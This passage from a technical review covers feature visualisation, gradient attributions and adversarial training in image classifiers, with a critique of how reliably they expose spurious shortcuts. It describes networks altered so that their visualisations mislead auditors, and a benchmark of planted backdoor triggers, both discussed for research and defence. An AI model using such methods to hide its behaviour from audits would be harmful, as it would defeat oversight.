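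In both searches, people saw training images and heat maps alongside the optimised pictures, so the results do not show how well visualisation works alone. Both also needed an adversarially trained network, because the same optimisation on a standard network mostly produces noise. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss cues without a visible location, such as gender. A colour cast could be equally hard to find.

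### What the maximum leaves out

A feature visualisation shows what activates a unit most, not how the unit responds to ordinary images. Suppose two units both reach their maximum activation of 1 on a bright red 7. On a green 7, one has an activation of 0.95 and the other 0. Their visualisations could be identical, although only the second depends heavily on colour. Robustness training could therefore greatly reduce a network's reliance on colour without removing the red from its visualisations.

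Olah and colleagues recommend comparing visualisations with dataset images that activate the unit to different degrees. They also generate several visualisations of a unit at once and optimise them to differ from one another. For one neuron, a single visualisation suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads, but a varied set suggested that it responded to fur texture. The dataset images supported the second interpretation, since they included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

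Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turn the point about maxima into a theorem. They imagine a user who knows which images maximise and minimise a function $f$, and the value of $f$ for each. If $f$ can be any neural network, the user cannot guarantee a better prediction of $f(x)$ for a new image $x$ than the midpoint of the two values, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

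This holds even for linear functions with more than one input. The uniform red field is the best image for model A and for any other model that computes $\sum_p w_p(r_p-g_p)$ with positive weights. If one corner pixel has a weight of 8.2 and the other eight have 0.1 each, the maximum is 9, as in model A, but a red stroke in the middle column scores only 0.3, compared with 3 in model A. We can't tell from the red field that this second model depends mostly on a single pixel.

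The theorem rules out a guarantee that feature visualisations are reliable, but they may still be useful in practice. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) objects that test sets have the same weakness, since two models can agree on every test image and differ on other images. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how often visualisations of ordinary networks are misleading.

### Networks altered to mislead

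Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. In one example, they took InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) and built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a doughnut as its visualisation. The trick is a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the artificial images that occur during visualisation. If $D$ is an existing doughnut unit, $F$ an existing feather unit and $k$ a large constant, one can write the new unit as

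$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, $E=1$, so the first term is zero and $A=F$. During visualisation, $E=0$ and $A=D$. Applying this to the whole last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method, which needs no classifier, adds units to a ResNet-50 layer. These units stay at zero for natural images and switch on only at the much higher activations that visualisation produces. With them added, all 512 units in the layer had nearly the same visualisation, and accuracy did not change.

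These results matter most for outside audits, where a developer might want to hide a shortcut. Ordinary training is not designed to produce such a circuit. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether standard networks also process visualisations differently from photographs by comparing activations layer by layer in an unaltered InceptionV1. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how similar the order of a layer's units, ranked by activation, is for two images. They rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

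In the first two thirds of the layers, a class visualisation resembled photographs of its own class about as little as photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. A visualisation and a photograph can therefore both score highly for "cat" through largely different units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them.

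### Does a natural path make the picture reliable?

Tagade and Rumbelow tried to answer this criticism with pictures that the network processes more like photographs. To make these pictures, which they call prototypes, they optimise pixels directly instead of Fourier coefficients, penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, and use much stronger random shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

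For eleven ImageNet classes, each prototype's activations were compared with the average activations of 100 photographs. In ResNet-18, the mean Spearman correlation across layers was 0.54 for prototypes, 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. By this measure, the prototypes pass the test that the older visualisations failed. Results for InceptionV1 were similar.

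But they chose the random transformations by trying 125 combinations on the goldfish class and keeping the one with the highest correlation. Goldfish was not among the eleven test classes, so the improvement does carry over to other classes. But a prototype can also be closer to the average than a photograph is simply because it lacks the peculiarities of a single scene.

A natural path is not enough to explain a network's behaviour. A photograph of a cow on grass has a natural path by definition, yet it does not show whether the network recognises the cow or the grass. A prototype containing both would not show this either. Geirhos and colleagues likewise describe their test as necessary but not sufficient.

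Tagade and Rumbelow also used prototypes to predict errors. The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted lower accuracy for people with darker skin. ResNet-18 correctly classified 72.5% of the gown pictures with lighter-skinned people and 60% of those with darker-skinned people. With about 50 pictures in each set, the standard error of the difference is around nine percentage points, so the 12.5-point gap could be due to chance.

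Tagade and Rumbelow noticed that the prototype for "academic gown" had a much clearer face than the one for "mortarboard", the square graduation cap. As they predicted, accuracy on mortarboards was lower when the picture included a face, at 70.5% compared with 92.3% without one. The average probability for "academic gown" was also higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.05. But the pictures with faces may have differed in other ways, such as the size of the cap, so removing the face from the same photographs would be a better test of whether the model relies on it. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that their method does not address fooling circuits.

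### Can people read the pictures?

Even a visualisation that accurately reflects the network is useless if people misread it. Geirhos and colleagues cite several studies in which people struggled to interpret visualisations. In one, Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that natural images explained a network's activations better than the best feature visualisations did. However, natural images mix cues that occur together, and separating those cues is a main reason to use optimisation.

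Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people could use synthetic pictures to find planted shortcuts. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 so that twelve triggers each led to a particular wrong class. Four were small patches, such as a smiley that caused any picture to be classified as "bullfrog". Four were styles that changed the look of the whole image, such as jellybeans or wood grain. The other four were natural objects, such as a fork that caused a picture to be classified as "cicada".

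For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trigger and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the average of the published scores for each type of trigger.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier visualisation, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier visualisation, class output | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
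| CPPN visualisation, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN visualisation, class output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generated patch, altered activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generated patch, fine-tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Natural patches (SNAFUE) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

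The CPPN versions generate the image with a small network instead of Fourier coefficients. This alone raised the score for the same class outputs from 12% to 37%, so the choice of parameterisation can determine whether a person recognises the cue. TABOR reconstructs a trigger within an image, while the patch methods look for a patch that changes the model's answer when pasted into other images. Two of the patch methods use an image generator, and SNAFUE searches for real photographs that resemble the generated patches.

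People did worst on style triggers, which cover the whole image, as a colour cast does, and no method averaged more than 27% on them. The benchmark has only twelve triggers, and answering multiple-choice questions is easier than finding an unknown cue. Planted triggers also tend to have an unusually strong effect on the output, which would make them easier to find than real shortcuts. On the other hand, the pictures for "bullfrog" also reflect what the network learned from ordinary frogs, which can make the trigger harder to see. A shortcut that appears in most training images of a class might be easier to see.

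*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition with the same network. Tagade and Rumbelow entered with Prototype Generation and correctly guessed three of four secret triggers, while two other entries identified all four. Tagade and Rumbelow first had to change their objective, because maximising the class score tended to hide triggers behind stronger natural features. A visualisation can therefore show only the object even when the network also uses a weaker shortcut.

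### More recognisable pictures

Newer methods have made visualisations easier to recognise. *VITAL* (2025) matches the network's internal features for the generated picture to those for reference images. It produces cleaner class pictures than several earlier methods, though it still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. One of its tests checks whether CLIP, a model that links images and text, recognises the intended class, but a clear picture of a hummingbird could pass even if the network relied on feeders to identify hummingbirds. The reference images come from ImageNet's training set, so they may also introduce objects that appear alongside the class but aren't part of it.

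*ProDG* (2026) uses the image generator FLUX to make prototypes without access to the training data. Generators can make pictures realistic, but *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to tell what came from the generator and what came from the network under study. *SALVE* (2025) visualises features instead of single neurons. It finds these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active components. This may help when one neuron responds to several unrelated things, but the picture still shows only what activates the feature most strongly.

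A related technique, network inversion, trains a generator to produce many images that fit what a classifier has learned. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) used it to compare fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. They added a white 4-by-4-pixel patch to the training images of four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, in a different position for each class. Then they tested the networks with and without the patch.

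All three types of model had nearly perfect accuracy with the patch and did much worse without it. The transformers lost the most accuracy and the convolutional networks the least. This fits the DSprites results, where only the convolutional network learned cues other than colour. The reconstructed images seemed to follow the same order. Convolutional networks produced recognisable objects, while transformers produced distorted images full of patch-like marks.

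The reconstructions add little to the accuracy results, because Suhail and Sethi judged them by eye. Transformers may also be harder to invert, which would make their reconstructions look distorted even without a shortcut. Applying the same procedure to networks trained without the patch would help show whether the distortion comes from the shortcut or from the difficulty of inversion.

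## What does adversarial training change in gradients and visualised features?

Researchers who look for shortcuts with feature visualisation often use adversarially trained networks, because visualising their features produces much more recognisable images. One explanation is that adversarial training changes which features a network uses. Ilyas and colleagues, who defined robust and non-robust features, tested this idea by building training sets that contain mainly one kind or the other.

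### Training sets with one kind of feature

They began by training a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training image $x$, they then looked for a new image $x_r$ that produces nearly the same activations $g$ in the network's penultimate layer:

$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

The search started from another training image, chosen at random, and the new image received the label of $x$. The new image therefore contains the features of $x$ that the adversarially trained network responds to, while anything left of the starting image is unrelated to the label. A second set, built the same way from a standard network, served as a control. The table shows how networks trained on each set performed on ordinary test images, with and without an attack (an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25).

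| Training method | Training images | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.83% | 82.48% |
| Standard | Built from the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Standard | Built from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% |

A network trained in the standard way on images built from an adversarially trained network was fairly robust, even though its training included no adversarial examples. The fragility of standard networks therefore comes partly from patterns in their training images.

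In another experiment, they altered each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. In one version the new class was random. In the other it depended on the old class, so all the dogs might be labelled "frog". Networks trained on these images classified ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly 63.3% of the time in the random version and 43.7% in the other, compared with 10% for guessing. To people, the dogs labelled "frog" still looked like dogs, so a network that had learned from their visible content would have called real dogs frogs. It must have learned faint patterns that also occur in real frogs.

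From these results, we would expect adversarial training to remove patterns that people can't see and leave features that they can. The results provide little evidence about shortcuts, which can also be visible. If the adversarially trained network relied on the sky behind aeroplanes, the images built from it would contain the sky too.

### Gradients and pictures that people can read

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The gradients looked noisy for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other features that matter to human vision. The researchers attribute this to the attack used in training, which makes small changes to pixels. People ignore such changes, so a network that learns to ignore them too should respond to images more as people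 do.

Adversarial training also made feature visualisations easier to interpret. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximised single activations in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 by plain gradient ascent, without any penalty for unnatural images. The results from a standard network often resembled the starting image or showed patterns that people could not interpret, while those from an adversarially trained network showed recognisable features. In the adversarially trained network, maximising the same activation from different starting images produced the same concept, which also appeared in the test images that produced the highest values of that activation.

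Adversarial training removes one doubt about feature visualisation, because the method no longer needs a penalty that might itself create or hide structure. Ilyas and colleagues argue that penalties for unnatural pictures hide features that standard networks use. Even without a penalty, a visualisation shows only what activates a unit most.

Engstrom and colleagues also tried to reconstruct images from their activations. They changed one image until its penultimate-layer activations closely matched those of a second, unrelated image. With a standard network, the result still looked nearly identical to the first image, whereas with the adversarially trained network it resembled the second. This worked even for images from classes absent from the training data.

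The reconstructions suggest that adversarially trained networks encode a good deal of information about an image that isn't needed for classification, which could include spurious features. If a reconstruction reproduced an image's background, that would be direct evidence that the network encodes the background.

### From texture to shape

Finding out which features adversarially trained networks rely on requires changing the images. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Adversarial training, with an $\ell_2$ attack budget of 3, reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 17 to 26 percentage points, depending on the architecture.

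They used the same cue-conflict pictures as Wolff and Wolff, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Of the pictures that a network classified by shape or texture, the standard networks classified 24.56% by shape on average, and the adversarially trained ones 67.08%.

Other tests removed one cue instead of setting two against each other. Chen and colleagues destroyed the overall shape by cutting each image into a grid of 4, 16 or 64 patches and shuffling them. They removed texture by converting images to pure black and white or reducing the objects to silhouettes. They used only images that both versions of the network classified correctly before the changes, so differences in ordinary accuracy do not distort the comparison. Each cell gives the result for the standard network, then for the adversarially trained one.

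| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape followed in cue-conflict pictures | 26.39% / 65.32% | 25.08% / 65.56% | 22.20% / 70.36% |
| Accuracy on shuffled patches | 34.59% / 16.92% | 49.74% / 31.15% | 58.04% / 34.46% |
| Accuracy in black and white | 20.08% / 35.25% | 43.48% / 44.55% | 16.96% / 53.89% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 7.72% / 9.30% | 10.17% / 24.12% | 3.95% / 22.30% |

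The shuffled patches support the cue-conflict result for all three architectures, since the adversarially trained networks lost much more accuracy than the standard ones when shuffling removed the overall shape. The black-and-white images are especially relevant to colour shortcuts because they contain no hue. ResNet-50 improved greatly on them, with the largest gain of the three networks, but GoogLeNet hardly improved.

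Chen and colleagues also replaced the textures with random artistic styles. Adversarial training raised the scores of AlexNet and ResNet-50 by a few points but lowered GoogLeNet's from 13.74% to 12.54%.

A preference for shape also doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise shapes when they are hard to see. Fog and low contrast leave outlines in place but make them fainter. When adversarial training replaced standard training, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 64.46% to 3.72% on foggy images and from 61.50% to 3.40% on low-contrast images.

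### Was the original bias towards texture?

The cue-conflict test is open to dispute. Wolff and Wolff found that masking the texture around the object was alone enough to make a standard 50-layer network follow shape about two thirds of the time, nearly as often as the adversarially trained networks did on average. Some of the effect of adversarial training could therefore come from ignoring texture around the object rather than on it. The percentages also exclude pictures that a network classified by neither cue, which made up between 27% and 44% of the 1,200 pictures.

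In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoided this forced choice by suppressing shape, texture and colour separately and comparing how people and networks responded. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture, and that modern training methods and architectures considerably reduce the reliance on local shape.

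Shuffling large patches of an image can preserve local shape, such as the outline of an eye or a wheel, but it destroys the outline of the whole animal or car. The drop in adversarially trained networks' performance on shuffled images is therefore consistent with a shift from local to overall shape as well as a shift from texture to shape. Either would be a real change in what the networks rely on. Whether they now use a core feature matters more here than whether the earlier cue is called texture. Neither test settles this, because an overall outline can belong to an object in the background.

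Burgert and colleagues also found that the features models rely on vary by field. Models relied most on shape for everyday photographs, more on colour for medical images, and more on texture for satellite and aerial images. ImageNet results are therefore weak evidence about whether adversarial training would reduce a skin-lesion classifier's use of colour.

### Smoother filters, more colour detectors

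Chen and colleagues also examined the filters in the networks' first convolutional layer, which are small and can be displayed directly as colour images. After adversarial training, these filters looked smoother in all three architectures, and many colourful edge detectors became black and white.

The researchers measured roughness by total variation. Its average over the convolutional layers fell from 110.20 to 63.59 in AlexNet and from 36.53 to 22.79 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 it rose slightly, from 18.35 to 19.96, so not all of that network became smoother. AlexNet's smoother first layer blocked random pixel noise that the standard one passed on.

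Colour processing increased deeper in the network, even though the edge detectors are black-and-white. Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection, which compares the regions where a channel is active with hand-labelled regions in a set of images. The labels cover about 1,400 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. The method names each channel after the concept whose regions it matches best.

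| Change in the number of channels | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | +117% | +102% |
| Texture | +7% | +34% |
| Object | −28% | −20% |

In ResNet-50, too, colour and texture detectors became more common, and about 10% of the channels the researchers examined shifted to these simpler features. The increases were often larger in higher layers. Those layers receive all their information through the first layer, so some first-layer filters must still transmit colour even if the edge detectors do not.

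A network can rely more on shape while containing fewer object detectors and more texture detectors, partly because channels with texture labels can also respond to parts of an object's shape. A channel labelled "striped" responds to a simple pattern, which could be a zebra's coat, a row of bars or the edge of a tool. One AlexNet channel labelled "spiralled" responded to circular patterns, including car wheels and clocks. Such patterns can help to identify an object by its outline.

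Chen and colleagues tested this by switching off each channel in turn and counting how many correct shape-based and texture-based answers were lost on cue-conflict pictures. Switching off the "spiralled" channel removed 18 shape-based answers and 22 texture-based ones. On average, texture channels affected almost twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones in the standard AlexNet, but about equal numbers of each in the adversarially trained AlexNet. Texture detectors therefore help to recognise shapes, which resolves the apparent contradiction, at least for AlexNet.

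The paper goes further and describes the channels of the adversarially trained AlexNet as generalists, favouring neither shape nor texture. The raw counts don't fully support this, because the network originally gave nearly twice as many shape answers as texture answers. Losing equal numbers of each therefore means losing a larger proportion of the texture answers.

Training on images with randomised textures, which also makes networks use shape, led to similar changes in their detectors. A ResNet-50 trained only on such images followed shape 81.37% of the time, but had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard network. Fine-tuning it on ordinary ImageNet images made it follow texture 79.7% of the time and gave it more object detectors. The number of texture detectors is therefore a poor predictor of whether a network relies on texture.

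More colour detectors are evidence that a network encodes colour prominently, but the experiments that switched off channels compared only shape with texture, so they don't show how much the output depends on hue. Among its object detectors, the adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer dog channels and 13 fewer cat channels, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceiling. This change also matters for shortcuts because sky and ceiling are simple, smooth regions that are usually background.

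### A digit and an uninformative block

An adversarially trained network may also have clearer gradients even though the same part of the image still determines its answers. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST to test this. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains the same square pattern in every image. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

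Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the null block left almost all predictions unchanged, so neither kind of network relied on it. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, showed the same difference.

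Shah and colleagues call the error "feature leakage". A standard network's gradient highlights places where a digit could appear in other images, as well as where it appears in this one. To check this explanation, they trained standard networks on a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. These networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

A simplified version of the task helps to explain why. An input has ten numbers, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One of the first five numbers, chosen at random, equals $y$, and all the others are zero. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a solution of the kind that standard training tends towards whose gradient has the same size at all five possible positions. The simplest rule with this property adds up the five numbers:

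$$F_1(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}x_i, \qquad F_2(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}s(x_i)$$

The second rule ignores small values. The function $s$ sets any number between $-0.35$ and $0.35$ to zero and moves all others 0.35 closer to zero. Both rules classify every unaltered input correctly. An attacker can lower each number in the input $(1,0,0,0,0)$ by 0.35, the $\ell_\infty$ budget that Shah and colleagues used.

| Rule | Score before attack | Score under attack | Gradient before attack |
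|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1$, plain sum | 1 | $0.65-4\times0.35=-0.75$ | $(1,1,1,1,1)$ |
| $F_2$, ignoring small values | 0.65 | 0.30 | $(1,0,0,0,0)$ |

The attacker defeats the plain sum by making small changes at the four empty positions. A rule that withstands the attack must be insensitive to these changes, which also removes the empty positions from its gradient. In the experiment, adversarial training produced gradients that clearly highlighted the position with the signal. The network stops responding to small changes at the empty positions, but on ordinary inputs the same number determines its answer before and after adversarial training.

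Shah and colleagues tested gradients on ordinary photographs by training one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then comparing their accuracies. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients in standard ResNets were less useful than those with the smallest when the researchers kept fewer than about 40% of the pixels. In adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were consistently more useful. With three other architectures and 20% of the pixels kept, the accuracy advantage of the largest gradients was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training and about 15 points after adversarial training.

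This test assumes that the new network learns the same features as the old one. It also measures only whether pixels predict the label, so a gradient that highlighted a spurious background would score well if the background also predicted the label in the test images.

### Why do the gradients become legible?

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a case in which one can calculate the gradient. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds around the averages $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The gradient of the best standard classifier points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which gives a large weight to any feature with very little variation, even if the classes barely differ in it. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget replaces $\Sigma$ with

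$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. Suppose the class averages are $\pm(1,\,0.1)$ and the two features have variances of 1 and 0.01. The standard gradient is $(1,\,10)$, so the feature with the tiny difference dominates. With $\lambda=1$, the gradient becomes about $(0.38,\,0.09)$, and the feature with the large difference dominates instead. The gradient now points more nearly along the difference between the two class averages, which looks like a blurred picture of what distinguishes them.

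Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more general account. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and can be pictured as a curved surface, or manifold, in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Small changes along the surface, such as slightly widening a wing, produce other realistic images, while changes that leave the surface look like noise. Srinivas and colleagues prove that a network is insensitive to very small random changes that leave the surface if and only if its gradient lies along the surface.

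Robustness training does not know where the surface is, so why would it remove only one kind of sensitivity? Their argument uses gradient-norm regularisation, a relative of adversarial training that penalises the squared length of the gradient. This length splits into a part along the surface and a part that leaves it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\lVert\nabla_{\mathrm{on}}f(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\nabla_{\mathrm{off}}f(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

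Here $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell classes apart, so reducing $\nabla_{\mathrm{on}}f$ eventually makes its predictions worse. Reducing $\nabla_{\mathrm{off}}f$ does not make predictions on real images worse, so training can remove this noisy part of the gradient first.

Their experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 fit this account. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With little or no robustness training, the classifiers were more sensitive to changes that left the surface than to changes along it. Moderate robustness training reversed this pattern while accuracy stayed high. Stronger training also reduced sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy fell steeply.

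Srinivas and colleagues measured legibility by comparing each gradient with the direction that, according to an image generator, makes a picture more typical of real images. The similarity was highest at an intermediate level of robustness. Adversarial training, gradient-norm regularisation and training with random noise all produced this pattern, so legible gradients are not specific to one method. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robustness training always works this way.

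### A shortcut can be legible too

Neither explanation distinguishes core from spurious features. On Colored MNIST, the average images of the two classes differ mainly in colour, so a gradient that points along that difference would mostly reflect colour. It would also be smooth and roughly follow the area the digits cover.

Srinivas and colleagues use a different criterion to separate the parts of an image that matter from those that don't. They call a part a distractor if it is statistically independent of the label, and signal otherwise. The best possible classifier has no gradient on distractors. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label in the training set, so water counts as signal and can have a legible gradient under their theory. In Colored MNIST, the best prediction for the training data depends on colour, so the best possible classifier's gradient must include colour.

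Their own distractor test added a letter "A" to MNIST images. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was larger than for a standard network. This experiment and the BlockMNIST one are good evidence that adversarial training removes irrelevant content from gradients. But the letter, like the null block in BlockMNIST, had no connection with the label, so neither experiment tested a cue that predicted the label in training and misled the network later. In the SMERF simulations, the maps of adversarially trained networks also still failed for complex rules.

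The calculation with ten numbers gives the same answer if the signal is a shortcut. Suppose the five positions record the colour of a patch, with $+1$ for red and $-1$ for green. The rule that ignores small values still relies entirely on the patch, and its gradient now marks the patch's exact position.

Adversarial training could even increase reliance on a shortcut. Tsipras and colleagues describe a task with one strong feature, which equals the label $+1$ or $-1$ in 95% of cases, and many weak ones. If there are 1,600 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, their average predicts the label more than 99.9% of the time, so a standard classifier relies mainly on them. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can reverse the weak features' relationship to the label but cannot change the strong feature's sign. Adversarial training therefore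 makes the classifier rely on the strong feature, and it is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues use the example to explain why robust networks can be less accurate. Their mathematics would be the same if the strong feature were the water behind a bird and the weak features were fine details of its feathers. Adversarial training would then make the classifier's gradient simpler and easier to read by moving it from the bird to the background.

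## Does adversarial training reduce reliance on spurious features?

In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training makes a classifier rely on one strong feature instead of many weak ones, and that strong feature could be spurious. Moayeri and colleagues studied this possibility, first in a linear model and then in networks trained on ImageNet. They conclude that adversarial training makes networks rely more on the background, especially when the training attack uses the $\ell_2$ norm.

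### The loss under attack

Their linear model predicts a number $Y$ instead of a class. They define $Y=\langle X,\theta^*\rangle+W$, where $X$ is the vector of features, $W$ is random noise, and the true weights $\theta^*$ are zero for every spurious feature. The features follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The spurious features can correlate with the core ones, but they add no information about $Y$ once the core features are known. With enough data, standard training therefore finds $\theta^*$ and gives the spurious features no weight.

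An attacker can now change $X$ by an amount whose $\ell_p$ norm is at most $\varepsilon$. If the model has weights $\theta$, this shifts its prediction by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The attacker always pushes the prediction further from the true value, so an error of size $|r|$ grows to $|r|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$. Squaring this and averaging over the data gives the loss that adversarial training minimises:

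$$L(\theta)=c_2\,s^2+\big(c_1 s+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2, \qquad s^2=(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*)+\sigma^2$$

Here $s^2$ is the clean squared error (the average squared error without an attack), and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise $W$. The constant $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ is the average absolute value of a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$.

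The attack adds a penalty on the size of the weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $q$ depends on the attacker's norm. This size is the ordinary length of the weight vector for an $\ell_2$ attack and the sum of the absolute weights for an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

Suppose a core and a spurious feature nearly always agree, so a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each and make almost the same predictions. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the first model's prediction by 0.5. Against the second model, the attacker must split the budget between two features and can shift the prediction by only $0.5\times\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx0.35$. Spreading weight onto the spurious feature therefore makes the model harder to attack. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both features by 0.5 and shift either model's prediction by 0.5, so spreading the weight doesn't help.

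### A case with two features

This example has one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The true weights are $(1,0)$, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker's budget is 0.5. The table compares three sets of weights, with the core weight listed first. The second row is the best model that uses only the core feature.

| Weights | Clean error | Loss under $\ell_2$ attack | Loss under $\ell_\infty$ attack | Clean error if the correlation becomes −0.8 |
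|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.010 |
| (0.93, 0) | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.015 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.026 | 0.302 | 0.405 | 0.154 |

For the weights $(0.8, 0.2)$, the clean error is $0.2^2+0.2^2-2\times0.8\times0.2^2+0.1^2=0.026$, so $s\approx0.161$. The weight vector has a length of about 0.825, so the loss under $\ell_2$ attack is $0.363\times0.026+(0.798\times0.161+0.5\times0.825)^2\approx0.302$.

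Under $\ell_2$ attack, the model that uses the spurious feature has a lower loss than every model that does not. The best weights are about $(0.80, 0.15)$, with a loss of 0.292. The attack penalty pushes the core weight below 1, which makes the model's predictions too small, and a little weight on the correlated feature partly corrects this. Under $\ell_\infty$ attack, the core-only model in the second row is the best possible, and any weight on the spurious feature raises the loss.

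The last column shows the clean error if the correlation reverses in new data. For the model with weights $(0.8, 0.2)$, the error rises from 0.026 to 0.154. The core-only models are unaffected.

The protection against $\ell_\infty$ attacks depends on the features' scale. If the spurious feature is multiplied by 5, the model can make the same predictions with a spurious weight of 0.04 instead of 0.2. The absolute weights then sum to 0.84 instead of 1, and the loss under $\ell_\infty$ attack falls from 0.405 to 0.310, below the core-only model's 0.322. The attacker can still change the feature by 0.5, which is now small compared with the feature's normal variation.

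Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the sum of squared weights. The share rose with the budget under $\ell_2$ attacks and under $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of all changes. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it rose only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they disturbed the correlations with random noise, models that used all the features did consistently worse than models that used only the core ones.

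### Where the theory stops

The theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input. This is reasonable for a background or an extra object, but not for colour, as Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis also concerns the average loss over the whole distribution, so it doesn't cover training on a limited number of images.

The theoretical model is also unusually favourable to standard training, which produces no reliance on the spurious feature, so adversarial training can only leave reliance at zero or increase it. Real networks usually rely on shortcuts after standard training, as on Waterbirds, so adversarial training could in principle reduce that reliance. The theory shows one way adversarial training can create reliance on a spurious feature, but we need experiments to know how adversarial training affects a network that already has shortcuts.

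### Changing the background

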